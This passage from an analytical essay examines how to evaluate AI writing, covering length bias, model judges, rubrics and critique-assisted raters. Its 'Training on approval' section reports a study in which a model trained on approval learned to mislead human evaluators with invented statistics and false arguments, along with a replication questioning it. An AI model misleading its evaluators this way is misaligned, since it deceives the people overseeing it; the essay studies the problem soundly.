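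Yang and colleagues rightly avoid calling all of this bias. The excellent text was typically twice as long as the intermediate one, and in those cases the formula made the new version three times as long as the old. A model filling that much space will probably raise points the first version left out, and a lawyer may reasonably value them. The rewriting may also have added padding, in which case the figure understates how much the lawyers liked length for its own sake.

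In the original comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-quality text 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If each extra word had added to a text's appeal, the second figure should have been much higher. Yang and colleagues suggest that raters may notice which text is longer more than they notice by how much. If so, a correction like Arena's, which grows with the relative difference in length, would be too small for slight differences and too large for big ones.

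A cleaner experiment would use short and long versions of both the better text and the weaker one. Editors would check that the long versions made no new points. Padding a legal memo without adding substance is fairly easy, but padding a story is harder because a paragraph that adds no events may still change the pace or mood.

### Training on approval

Style biases do more harm when people judge AI writing, because developers train models on the same kind of preferences, so a model can learn whatever wins approval. Wen and colleagues studied how this training affects human evaluators. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. As stand-ins for human approval, they used reward models to score the answers and rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. Paid evaluators then judged outputs from before and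 after this training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model built from Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The 58.5% error rate is worse than chance, since each question had two possible answers and a coin toss would be wrong half the time. Evaluators spent as much time as before or slightly more, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent but false arguments.

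A later attempt to reproduce the result casts doubt on how far it applies. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious flaws in the original code. It cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, and the reward models received no passages at all, so the model could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages and switched to a newer model in the setting with Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original had shown no gain.

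They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people, so they haven't shown that evaluators would make fewer mistakes with the repaired version. The original error rates still measure how people judged those outputs, but it is now doubtful that ordinary training on questions with known answers produces such models.

The flaw may make the experiment more relevant to literature. Its reward models scored arguments without the information needed to judge whether they were right. A judge of fiction is in much the same position if the judge can't detect a story's best qualities. If the judge does detect a confident voice or a moving last line, a model trained on the judge's scores will learn to supply them whether or not the rest of the story justifies them.

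### When style is the substance

All these corrections assume that style is something added to a text's content, which is often false for literature. A poem's line breaks, sounds and word choice are most of what the poet made, so a paraphrase that keeps the content still loses most of the poem. If readers prefer one story because its sentences are beautiful, adjusting for sentence length and vocabulary would remove what made it better.

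A related problem is that the regression gives each feature a single weight, as if an extra unit of length or ornament were worth the same in every text. Sibley's point about pale colours also applies to prose. Short sentences suit a Hemingway story but would spoil a page of Proust, so a weight averaged over both would be wrong for each.

Some literary preferences may still be biases. A rater reading sixty stories may like lush description at first and be sick of it by the tenth. If a preference disappears when the same people read slowly, or read more of the same writer, that is a good reason to call it a bias. Some features aren't even part of the work, such as a chatbot's cheerful introduction to its poem.

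What a tester can safely correct therefore depends on what the text is for:

| Feature | In an explanation | In a poem |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Correct for it if the longer text covers no more | Leave it alone, or set a limit in advance |
| Formatting | Put both texts in the same format, unless layout is part of the test | Keep the line breaks and spacing |
| Confident tone | Check whether the facts justify the confidence | Leave it alone, since it belongs to the speaker's voice |
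| Flattery | Remove it | Remove it around the poem but not within it |
| Ornate vocabulary | Correct for it where a plain word would mean the same | Leave it alone |
| Ease of reading | Leave it alone, since clarity is a merit | Leave it alone, since the difficulty may be deliberate |

Judging a confident tone requires checking the facts, because "this drug is safe" and "this drug is probably safe" make different claims, and one of them may be wrong. A regression that deducted points for confidence without checking the facts would penalise a writer who was sure and correct. Raters may well also favour the clearer of two explanations, but adjusting for ease of reading would penalise a writer for explaining well.

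Which win rate to use also depends on the claim being tested. The raw rate measures whether ordinary readers prefer the model's stories, even if they prefer them for being longer. The adjusted rate estimates whether they would still prefer them at equal length. Publishing both shows how much of a model's lead depends on the adjustment.

For literary work, it is usually better to settle length and form before anyone writes. A tester can ask both writers for a sonnet or a 1,000-word story and leave every other choice to them. Models don't reliably keep to a length limit. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 60% for the best model to 7% for the worst. A program can count the words and send a draft back until it fits. The limit can still favour one side, because a writer who needs 5,000 words to build up to an ending can't show that skill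 in 1,000.

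## Using a language model as the judge

By the earlier estimate, a panel of nine would need 5,400 hours to compare fifty pairs of novels. A language model could do it in a small fraction of that time, and could compare a thousand pairs almost as easily as fifty. This is only useful if the model's judgments resemble those of the readers it replaces.

### How a model judge reaches a verdict

The simplest judge is zero-shot, a general-purpose model with no training or worked examples for this task. The tester gives it the request and the two texts, labelled A and B, lists what to look for, and asks which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential account of the method, also describes scoring one text at a time. This takes fewer judgments when there are many writers, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of writers.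 But single scores may miss small differences between two good texts, and may change when the tester switches judges.

Model judges often favour a text because of its position. Testers usually correct for this by asking twice and swapping the texts the second time. If the judge picks the same position both times, it has chosen each text once, and the tester can record a tie.

The same judge can also give different verdicts between runs, because a language model usually picks its next word at random from a list of likely ones. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts at a standard setting for that randomness. A tester can ask several times and take the majority verdict, or use the probabilities the model assigns to each score. If the judge gives a 60% chance to a score of 4 and a 40% chance to a score of 5, its average score is 4.4. Neither method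 removes bias, since a judge that overrates writing with many adjectives will do so on every run.

Rewording a question can change a model's scores more than randomness does. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (*CLIN*, 2026) had seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score 200 short Persian literary texts. When the researchers paraphrased the questions but kept the same criteria, Claude's new scores for elaboration (depth and richness of detail) had a correlation of only 0.36 with its old ones. They also tried showing a judge examples that people had scored, taking majority votes among three models, and having three models debate their scores. None of these methods consistently brought the scores closer to those of human raters.

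A tester with plenty of human verdicts can train a judge instead. The judge can be an ordinary reward model, which gives each text a number, or a model that reads both texts and answers with the letter of the better one. Either kind can also learn to write out its reasons first. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) says that people often prefer trained judges because these models perform better at a smaller size and are more resistant to common biases.

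### Matching readers' verdicts on stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written to the same prompt, each with at least ten votes. The winner had to be well ahead and posted later than the other story, so that it couldn't have won by having longer to collect votes. The longer story won in 65% of these pairs, so the researchers dropped pairs until length favoured neither side. That left 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training judges and 2,480 more recent pairs for testing them.

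| Judge | Share of test pairs on which it chose the readers' favourite |
|---|---|
| Trained, gives each story a number | 78% |
| Trained, answers with a letter | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| Trained, gives reasons and then a letter | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

The trained judges were far smaller than Claude, so five points is an impressive lead. But much of what they learned seems to be one forum's taste. When Fein and colleagues tested their best trained judge on five other sets of writing comparisons, it scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. One of the four was based on the *Art or Artifice?* stories, which human experts had found very unequal in quality.

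Fein and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the trained judge to pick the best and the worst. Crowd workers preferred the story it had picked as best 56.4% of the time. The researchers count this as support for their judge, but the support is weak, because readers agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance even on the stories it rated furthest apart.

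*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test, WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts, from poems to advertising copy. The researchers removed texts with factual errors or bad grammar and avoided pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored every text from 0 to 3, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed which text was better. Fourteen language models not trained as judges agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, and reward models that output only a number agreed 52.7% of the time.

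These averages hide large differences. On the English pairs, Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, both far above what guessing would produce over 1,200 pairs. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the 600 Chinese pairs, meaning it more often preferred the text that annotators had marked lower. Guessing would almost never produce a score that low over so many pairs. Its taste was apparently opposed to the annotators', much as the crowd's taste in poetry was opposed to the editors' in Lamb's experiment. On English scripts, thirteen of the fourteen judges scored below 50%, although there were only about two dozen such pairs.

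How developers trained a judge probably matters more than whether it reasons before deciding. Ying and colleagues conclude that judges of creative writing may need to reason first, because reward models that do so reached 81.8%. Only one model scored that high, on the English pairs, and it scored 73.3% in Chinese. The two other reasoning reward models scored between 50% and 63%. Among models not trained as judges, those built for reasoning did no better than the others. In LitBench, reasoning lowered a trained judge's score from 78% to 72%, perhaps because the judge learned its reasoning from GPT-4.1, which was right only 70% of the time.

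Judges also did worse on WritingPreferenceBench than on LitBench, though the comparison is rough. LitBench uses amateur stories whose vote counts differ clearly, while WritingPreferenceBench leaves out texts with obvious faults. A judge comparing a model with the best human writers would presumably have even fewer easy clues.

Scores for single texts can be even less informative. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 human stories from the same Reddit forum and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. People and one large open-source model rated every story out of five for creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who wrote it. The researchers compared how the people and the model ranked the human stories, using a rank correlation that is 1 when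 the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 for surprise and 0.23 for creativity. The highest was 0.31, for elaboration, the quality closest to length and detail. Modarres and colleagues found that a count of distinct words tracked human scores for elaboration better than their strongest judge did.

The judge in this study barely used its scale. It gave the human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, so if it awarded whole marks, at least 90 of the 100 stories received a five. The correlation of 0.23 would then depend on how people rated the ten or fewer stories that scored lower. Asking the judge to choose between two stories might have revealed differences that its scores didn't show.

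The newest judge named in these studies is GPT-5, which came out in 2025, so we don't know how well the models of late 2026 judge fiction. They may well do better, since the larger and stronger models generally beat the smaller ones in LitBench. But o3 came near the bottom of WritingPreferenceBench even though it was among the most capable models of its time.

### Better scores for summaries

Model judges look much better when they assess a summary against its source. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two freely available models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts in summarization and five crowd workers had already rated every summary on the same four criteria. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha to show how well the crowd's median score and the models' scores agree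 with the experts' median. The last column compares one expert at a time with the other two.

| Criterion | Crowd workers | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | A single expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency with the article | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Either model would be a much better substitute for the experts than the crowd workers on coherence, consistency and relevance. The crowd workers gave each summary nearly the same score on all four criteria, while the models' scores varied between criteria about as much as the experts' did. The summaries came from older systems that made more visible mistakes than current ones, which probably helped the models judge them.

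The fluency ratings show how a single agreement figure can mislead. The experts gave 86% of the summaries full marks, but the models marked most of them down. The summaries were all in lower case, and the definition of fluency mentioned capitalisation errors, so the models may have penalised the lack of capitals while the experts ignored it. Although the models scored the summaries too low, their rankings had a modest positive correlation with the experts' (0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5).

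Haldar and colleagues also examined the judges' internal states, the numbers a model computes just before it gives a score. They used 1,280 of the summaries to train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the experts' rating from those numbers, and tested it on the other 320. In seven of eight cases, the probe agreed with the experts better than the judge's own score did. For Gemma 3, agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.68 on coherence and from −0.42 to 0.56 on fluency.

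The probes had an advantage because they were trained on expert ratings and the judges were not shown any. Fitting the judges' reported scores to the expert ratings in the same way narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A poor score for surprise or creativity may therefore come from the way a model reports its assessment rather than from a failure to represent the quality, although the result doesn't show that a judge uses the information the probes found when it decides on a score. Someone could test this explanation by fitting probes to a judge as it reads the stories in Tutone's study. Training on human verdicts, as in LitBench, may work partly by teaching a model to report what it already represents.

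### A preference for AI writing

In Tutone and colleagues' study, people saw little difference between the human and AI stories. For creativity, they gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27, a gap that could easily be chance. The model judge gave every AI story a perfect five for creativity and for five other qualities. It rated the AI stories higher than the human ones on all eleven qualities. Because it gave so many AI stories the same score, its scores also didn't show which of the five models wrote best.

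The researchers call this self-preference, but two biases could produce it. A judge may favour its own writing, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), or it may favour a style that many models share. To separate the two, each model has to act as both writer and judge. Suppose people choose one model's stories over human stories 55% of the time, other models do so 70% of the time, and the model itself does so 75% of the time. Then 15 points of the bias reflect a preference the models share, and 5 are specific to the model judging its own stories.

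The taste that models share is the more serious problem for a claim of superhuman writing, because it biases every verdict towards the claim. Choosing a judge from a different company or using a panel of models doesn't remove that bias.

Hiding the author's name doesn't remove the bias towards AI style either, since Tutone's judge showed it without seeing a name. Naming the author could add a second bias, towards work labelled as human. Models learn from what people write, including a good deal of scorn for AI prose, so a judge might raise its score when told that a person wrote the story, as Sears and Weisberg's readers did. A judge could have both biases at once. The label's effect is easier to test in models than in people, because a person can't read a story for the first time twice. A tester can give a model the same story in three fresh conversations, labelled as human, labelled as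 AI and unlabelled.

### What a few trusted labels can correct

A tester can correct a biased judge without knowing where its bias comes from. The method needs a large set of pairs that the judge has compared and a small random sample of them that also have a trusted label, a verdict the tester accepts as correct. The estimated win rate is

judge's win rate on all pairs + (trusted win rate − judge's win rate on the labelled pairs)

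Suppose the judge picks a model's writing over a human's in 75% of 10,000 pairs. On 400 labelled pairs, the model's win rate is 76% by the judge's verdicts and 56% by the trusted verdicts. The judge evidently overstates the model's win rate by 20 points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 pairs is 55%.

The 400 labels are still what limits the precision. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much the judge can add. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted ones, even the best unbiased method multiplies the value of each trusted label by at most

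1 / (1 − ρ²)

This holds however many pairs the judge reads. ρ² provably can't exceed one half if the judge matches the trusted verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model being tested succeeds. In that case, using the judge reduces the number of trusted labels needed by at most half.

For example, if a model beats its human rivals in 90 of 100 pairs, and the judge is also right on 90, the best such judge identifies all ten of the model's losses but also reports ten wins as losses. Half of the losses it reports are therefore false. Here ρ² is 0.44, so the judge saves 44% of the labels. A judge that always declared the model the winner would also be right on 90 pairs, but it would save no labels.

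Agreement alone is a poor measure of a judge's value. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can still overstate or understate a model's success rate by 15 points. In their experiments with exam questions and chatbot answers, using a judge saved less than half of the labels, except when strong models judged much weaker ones. The saving can also be larger if judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could save up to three-quarters of the labels.

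Dorner and colleagues had in mind tasks where judging and doing are about equally hard, such as answering exam questions. Writing may be different, since many good critics can't write a good novel. In a comparison between writers, moreover, the model's "success" is its win rate. If a model wins 54% of its contests with human writers, a judge with 73% accuracy is above the threshold and the theorem sets no limit. But the judge's own accuracy does. When the two sides win about equally often and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice its accuracy minus one:

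| Judge's accuracy | ρ | Trusted labels saved, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 4% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 21% |
| 78% | 0.56 | 31% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 81% |

By Lee's rule, distinguishing a 54% win rate from a tie takes about 1,640 votes. A judge as accurate as LitBench's trained models would reduce that to about 1,130 at best, if it were as accurate on professionals' stories as those models were on Reddit stories. That reduction is useful, but the tester would still have to recruit a large panel.

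For writing, the trusted label depends on the claim. It may be the choice of a random member of the public or the verdict of a recognised critic. For explanations, it could be whether a reader answered a question correctly afterwards. When the claim concerns experts, crowd workers are no more trustworthy than a model, and Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to such raters too.

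Noisy labels also make a judge less useful. A judge that agrees with single raters 74% of the time, the human ceiling, can reduce the number of human votes needed by only about 23%. It may agree more often with a panel's majority, but each majority label requires nine readings. If the claim is that AI writing has merits nobody can yet see, there are no trusted labels, so there is no way to measure or correct the judge's bias.

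### Whether a judge can outdo its teachers

A judge trained on human verdicts can become better at predicting a panel's majority verdict than any of the people who supplied them. If the raters' mistakes are independent, they largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, and the judge learns what the verdicts have in common. It may still miss anything that the raters as a group missed.

A tester can easily check whether a judge matches the majority verdict more often than a human rater does, by leaving out one rater and comparing both the judge and that rater with the majority of the others. Haldar and colleagues' data come close to such a test. Their probes learned from expert ratings, and on coherence they reached an agreement of 0.68 with the experts' median, while single experts averaged 0.60 with their colleagues. On relevance the probes reached 0.54 and 0.59, against 0.42 for the experts.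 But the probes were compared with the median of three experts, and each expert with the median of only two, which is noisier and harder to predict. That difference alone may explain the experts' lower scores, and scoring both against the same two people would show whether it does.

Seeing merit that no panel sees is a different achievement, and agreement with a panel can't reveal it. Imagine that one story in each of 100 pairs really is better, and that the panel picks it in 80 of them. Three judges read the same pairs:

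| Judge | Pairs it gets right | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better than the panel | 85, including the panel's 80 | 95% |
| Much better than the panel | 95, including the panel's 80 | 85% |
| Worse than the panel | 65, all among the panel's 80 | 85% |

The best judge agrees with the human panel less often than the slightly better judge does, and exactly as often as the worst judge does. Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this for questions with two possible answers. If several models correctly answer every question the judge does, and some others, the judge will rank them in exactly the reverse of their true order. In this example, the human panel is the weaker judge.

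Only evidence from outside the panel could show which of the two judges with 85% agreement is the good one. In Spangher and colleagues' comparison, a rule-checking program provided that evidence for GPT-5.6. For a story, the nearest equivalent is a better-qualified reader. A tester could train a judge only on lay verdicts, collect the pairs on which it disagrees with a lay panel, and ask critics about them. If the critics usually sided with the judge, it would have detected something the lay readers missed. But the critics would have seen it too, so this would not be evidence of merit that no human reader can see.

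## Writing quality down as criteria and helping raters apply them

A rater who can't say which of two novels is better may still be able to say whether one has an ending that the plot didn't set up. Rubrics are used in the hope that raters can answer such questions. They replace one hard question about a whole text with many smaller ones and add up the answers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues gave their experts 14 yes-or-no tests of a story's quality, based on measures proposed by eight people with professional experience or training in creative writing. In one test, the experts judge whether the end of the story feels "natural and earned, as opposed to arbitrary or abrupt", in the wording reprinted in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025). A story's score is the number of tests it passes, so no single test is decisive.

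Small advantages add up over many tests. Suppose the better of two stories has a 60% chance of passing each test and the other has a 50% chance. On one test, the better story comes out ahead only 55% of the time, counting ties as half. Over 14 tests, it comes out ahead about 70% of the time if the results are independent, but they often aren't. Yang and colleagues point to the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a text influences the marks for individual criteria. In the extreme case, this means 14 results contain no more information than one.

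Other rubrics use graded levels and weights. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, describe a program that scores drafts this way. In their example, four criteria have weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, and a draft reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5:

(25 × 3 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 25 × 3) / 5 = 56 out of 100

This formula lets a strength on one criterion make up for a failure on another. If the ending had a weight of 25, a story with the worst possible ending and top marks for everything else would still score 80.

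*CreativityPrism* (2025) reuses the story tests to score language models, but keeps only those on which the experts' kappa was at least 0.4 and a model judge agreed with people well enough to pass a check. This makes the scores more repeatable, but it excludes the question of whether a story's elements form a satisfying whole, one of the two on which the experts agreed least. That question is probably the closest of the 14 to asking whether the story is good.

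### How much of readers' preference the criteria capture

Spangher and colleagues used real judgments to measure how much a list of criteria leaves out. The 317 million judgments in their dataset, CreativePreferences, come from seven fields and make up 42 prediction tasks. In some tasks the judgment comes from a gatekeeper, such as a conference that accepts or rejects a paper. In others an expert picks the best texts from a pool, or a crowd votes. About 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, and the rest are mostly totals of votes, likes and citations.

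The first of their three predictors used only programs. One program for assessing a story's plot gives points for length, for the number of paragraphs, and for keeping up the frequency of words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" after the first third. It can't detect whether one event causes another. Nearly all the programs measure surface features like these. Of the 940 program features, 17 test whether something works, and all 17 are for computer code.

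The second predictor added written criteria. A language model read each text and scored it on one criterion at a time, giving 1 if the text clearly met the criterion, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it failed. For stories, the most useful criteria included whether the prose can be read aloud without stumbling and whether small tensions keep the reader reading. The third predictor was a language model trained on the texts and their verdicts, so it could use any pattern it found.

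For story upvotes on Reddit, the score is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor of story upvotes | Score |
|---|---|
| Programs | 0.609 |
| Programs and the first set of written criteria | 0.650 |
| The same, after a search for more criteria | 0.665 |
| Model trained on the texts | 0.792 |

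The criteria's share of the predictable preference is their improvement over guessing divided by the trained model's:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

The figures given earlier for whole fields, such as 61% to 85% in fiction, humour and peer review, are shares of this kind. Single tasks, such as story upvotes, can fall well outside them. The shares also exclude whatever the trained model failed to predict, and it misranked about one in five pairs of stories.

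The gap would mean little if the researchers had simply missed some good criteria. They therefore showed language models the texts that the criteria had got wrong, asked for new criteria, and repeated this for several rounds. To estimate what was still missing, they borrowed a method for estimating how many species a survey has not yet found:

value still missing ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

The most that further searching should add to the score depends on the improvement from the last round (G) and the share of that round's proposed criteria that were new (μ). If the last round raised the score by 0.006 and 40% of its proposals were new, further searching should add at most 0.004. For story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that it would level off at 0.668. These estimates assume that a search finds the most valuable criteria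 first, so a rare but very valuable criterion could still be missing.

The gap could also be too large because the trained model had learned clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting. When the researchers removed the influence of such features, the model's score for stories fell to about 0.74. With that score, the criteria account for about 70% of the predictable preference instead of 57%. The correction probably goes too far, because it also removes the influence of length, and longer stories may be better.

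### What the missing part might be

Better wording, stronger model judges and other ways of combining the scores did not close the gap. This is good evidence that criteria of this kind, applied by current models, miss something many readers respond to. It may still be possible to write the missing part down. The study's criteria came from language models and a large collection of published rubrics and advice. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced editor might have done better.

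Some of what the criteria miss may be background information rather than taste that people can't put into words. Two annotators studied the texts that scored much higher with the trained model than on the criteria, and often found them clear, surprising or novel. Novelty is easy to name, but a judge who reads only one story can't tell how many others use the same idea. The model was trained on many stories from the same forum.

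The gap was largest for crowd votes and smallest for expert picks, and it tended to grow with the number of people involved in a decision (a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks). There was no gap for the Wigleaf Top 50, an annual selection of very short fiction.

On the Wigleaf picks, the gap disappeared because the trained model did badly too. The criteria scored 0.605 and the trained model no better than 0.593, so neither predicted the editor's choices much better than guessing. All the stories had already reached a longlist, so the editor was choosing among good ones, much as a judge would in a contest between a model and the best human writers. These scores don't support the idea that a rubric can capture an editor's taste.

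Spangher and colleagues also argue that selecting more strongly for stated criteria loses more of the unstated preference. They had three language models write 18 responses to each prompt, added the human ones, and ranked the pool twice, once by the criteria and once with the trained model. On average, the trained model's top-ranked response placed above about 70% of the pool in the criteria ranking, while the top-ranked response by the criteria placed above only about 60% in the trained model's ranking.

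The direction of the result fits the researchers' argument, but no person judged these texts, so both rankings could be wrong. The researchers also used the scores only to rank texts, not to train a writing model. Better evidence comes from real stories that people had voted on. On those, the trained model picked the readers' favourite about six percentage points more often than scoring with the criteria did.

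One of the paper's examples suggests that part of the loss has a simpler cause, the weights given to the criteria. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based score was higher for a scene between a master and an apprentice, which had full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The trained model gave the higher rank to a first-person account with the opposite marks. Voice was on the list, but the criteria model gave it too little weight. Better weights might capture some of what looks like unstated preference, although several other ways of combining the scores didn't help overall.

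### Passing a concept from one model to another

A criterion is useful only if the person or model applying it interprets it as its author intended. In a companion study, Spangher and colleagues tested whether one language model could convey 1,270 criteria to another. The first model received a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and marked texts yes or no. The second model saw 30 of the marked texts, but not the criterion, and inferred the rule behind the marks. The first model then applied this inferred rule to new texts. The researchers counted the criterion as conveyed if these marks matched the ones the first model gave under the original criterion.

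The researchers used 14 models of very different sizes and extrapolated how well each concept would be conveyed as models improved. For comparison, they included simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They estimated that 321 concepts were already conveyed about as well as these rules, 884 were still improving with more capable models, and the other 65 levelled off below that standard. None of the 65 reached it with GPT-5.6, which was far more capable than any of the 14 models.

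Concepts about identity and social groups made up 23% of the failures and 6% of the other concepts. The failures included parody, the target of a piece of satire and the originality of a premise. Only 2 of 367 concepts from creative writing failed, compared with 41 of 278 from humour. So for fiction, explaining individual criteria doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Models can convey many of them, or are getting better at it, but the whole list still falls well short of predicting what readers like.

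The count of 65 depends heavily on how the models' capability is measured. It dropped to 12 with one alternative measure and rose to 273 with another. A model can also pass on the wrong concept perfectly. If the first model labels text "funny" whenever it has a punchline, the second can infer that rule and score well, even though the rule doesn't capture what people find funny.

Comparisons with people suggest that this is a real concern. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 failed concepts, and people agreed at least moderately on 76% of those 37. For example, trained annotators identifying the target of a dark joke reached a kappa of 0.72. Of the 679 other concepts with such studies, people agreed poorly on 53%. A rubric that works well between models may therefore measure something other than what its human author meant.

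Adding examples made little difference. When the researchers added two texts that met the criterion and two that didn't for each of 449 concepts, the concepts were conveyed only slightly better with two of the larger models and slightly worse with some smaller ones. The experiment didn't test whether sample stories help human raters, and they may still do so.

### Rubrics against direct choices

Even an incomplete rubric might work better than asking raters which text is better. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on the legal texts described earlier, which a model had written to three standards. For some tasks, the 51 lawyers scored all three texts against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. For others, they compared the texts in pairs.

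| | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Text written to the higher standard came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation between the intended order and the pooled result | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A correlation of 1 means that the three standards came out in the intended order, and 0 means that the result was unrelated to that order. The correlations look further apart than the success rates for single judgments because each correlation combines many judgments. Every pair of standards received about 17 comparisons per task, enough to turn a 67% success rate into a fairly reliable majority.

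The rubrics did badly mainly because most of their questions didn't separate the texts. Two texts compared on a single criterion got the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. Direct comparison also did better than the rubrics with all eight model judges the researchers tried, so tired or careless lawyers can't be the whole explanation.

Length may explain much of the advantage of direct comparison, since a lawyer can see which of two memos is longer without reading either. By the earlier estimate, lawyers would prefer an excellent text to a weaker one of equal length only about 57% of the time, which is close to the rubrics' 54%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 57% comes from twelve lawyers and only from comparisons with excellent texts, and nobody adjusted the 54% for length. But the true advantage of direct comparison could be much smaller than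 it appears in the table.

There is also no independent proof that the texts differed in the intended way. The researchers asked the model to vary qualities such as analytical depth and nuance, but the rubrics covered what each legal task required. A memo can become more nuanced without meeting more of those requirements.

Direct choices between two texts are still better than rubric scores for deciding a contest between a model and a human writer. They take less time and don't require anyone to list every merit beforehand. A rubric is more useful for finding out why a text won. If raters fill it in before they choose, they may notice things they would have missed, but they may also overlook whatever the rubric leaves out. A tester could check for these effects by giving the rubric to only half the panel.

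### Critiques and judging in parts

A tester can also give raters a model's criticisms of the text. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Their model read a summary and pointed out possible problems, such as a missing fact or a claim that the source didn't support, and raters decided whether each criticism was right. With this help, raters found about 50% more flaws. The criticisms helped them find both ordinary mistakes and flaws in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

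The method works because checking a criticism is easier than finding the flaw. Someone who would never notice that a character's eyes change colour between chapters 3 and 19 can confirm it in a minute once a model cites the two lines. The method is limited, though, because even large models in the experiment seemed to have relevant knowledge about an answer that they didn't express in their critiques, much like the judges whose internal states predicted expert ratings better than the scores they gave.

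*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) divided up the work of summarising texts too long to check in one sitting. A model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and so on until one was left. A person could check each summary against the short text it was based on, without reading the whole book. The final summaries were sensible, and people who had read the books judged that about 5% of them matched the quality of human ones. But many read more like lists of events than coherent accounts, even though the raters had approved work of this kind at each step.

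That weakness would matter more in judging a novel, where a scene near the end may depend on a remark near the beginning. Summaries of earlier chapters help only if they include that remark. A novel divided into 200 passages has 19,900 pairs of passages, and knowing which ones matter takes much of the skill that the method was supposed to replace.

More recent tools also explain their scores. The program that Bai and colleagues built tells a writer why a draft reached level 3 on a criterion and not level 4, and suggests changes. In an experiment with 48 people, it raised their drafts' scores more than a plain rubric or ordinary written feedback did. A language model scored the drafts, though the researchers had checked its scores against experts' judgments. The experiment shows that such explanations help writers satisfy a rubric, but it didn't test whether the explanations make raters more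 accurate.

Both OpenAI experiments used summaries, which a rater can compare with their sources. Many flaws in a story are almost as easy to check. If a critique says that a dead character speaks in chapter 12, the rater can look at that chapter. Claims of merit are harder to check. A rater can confirm that the lamp from the first scene returns in the last, but can't tell just by looking whether its return is moving or heavy-handed. As Sibley warned, people are easy to fool about a quality they can't see for themselves.

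Helping raters only to find flaws could therefore bias the contest. A cautious, tidy story gives a critic little to object to, while an ambitious one may contain many things that look like mistakes. If models are better at avoiding contradictions than at writing something memorable, critiques would raise their win rate without making their stories any better.

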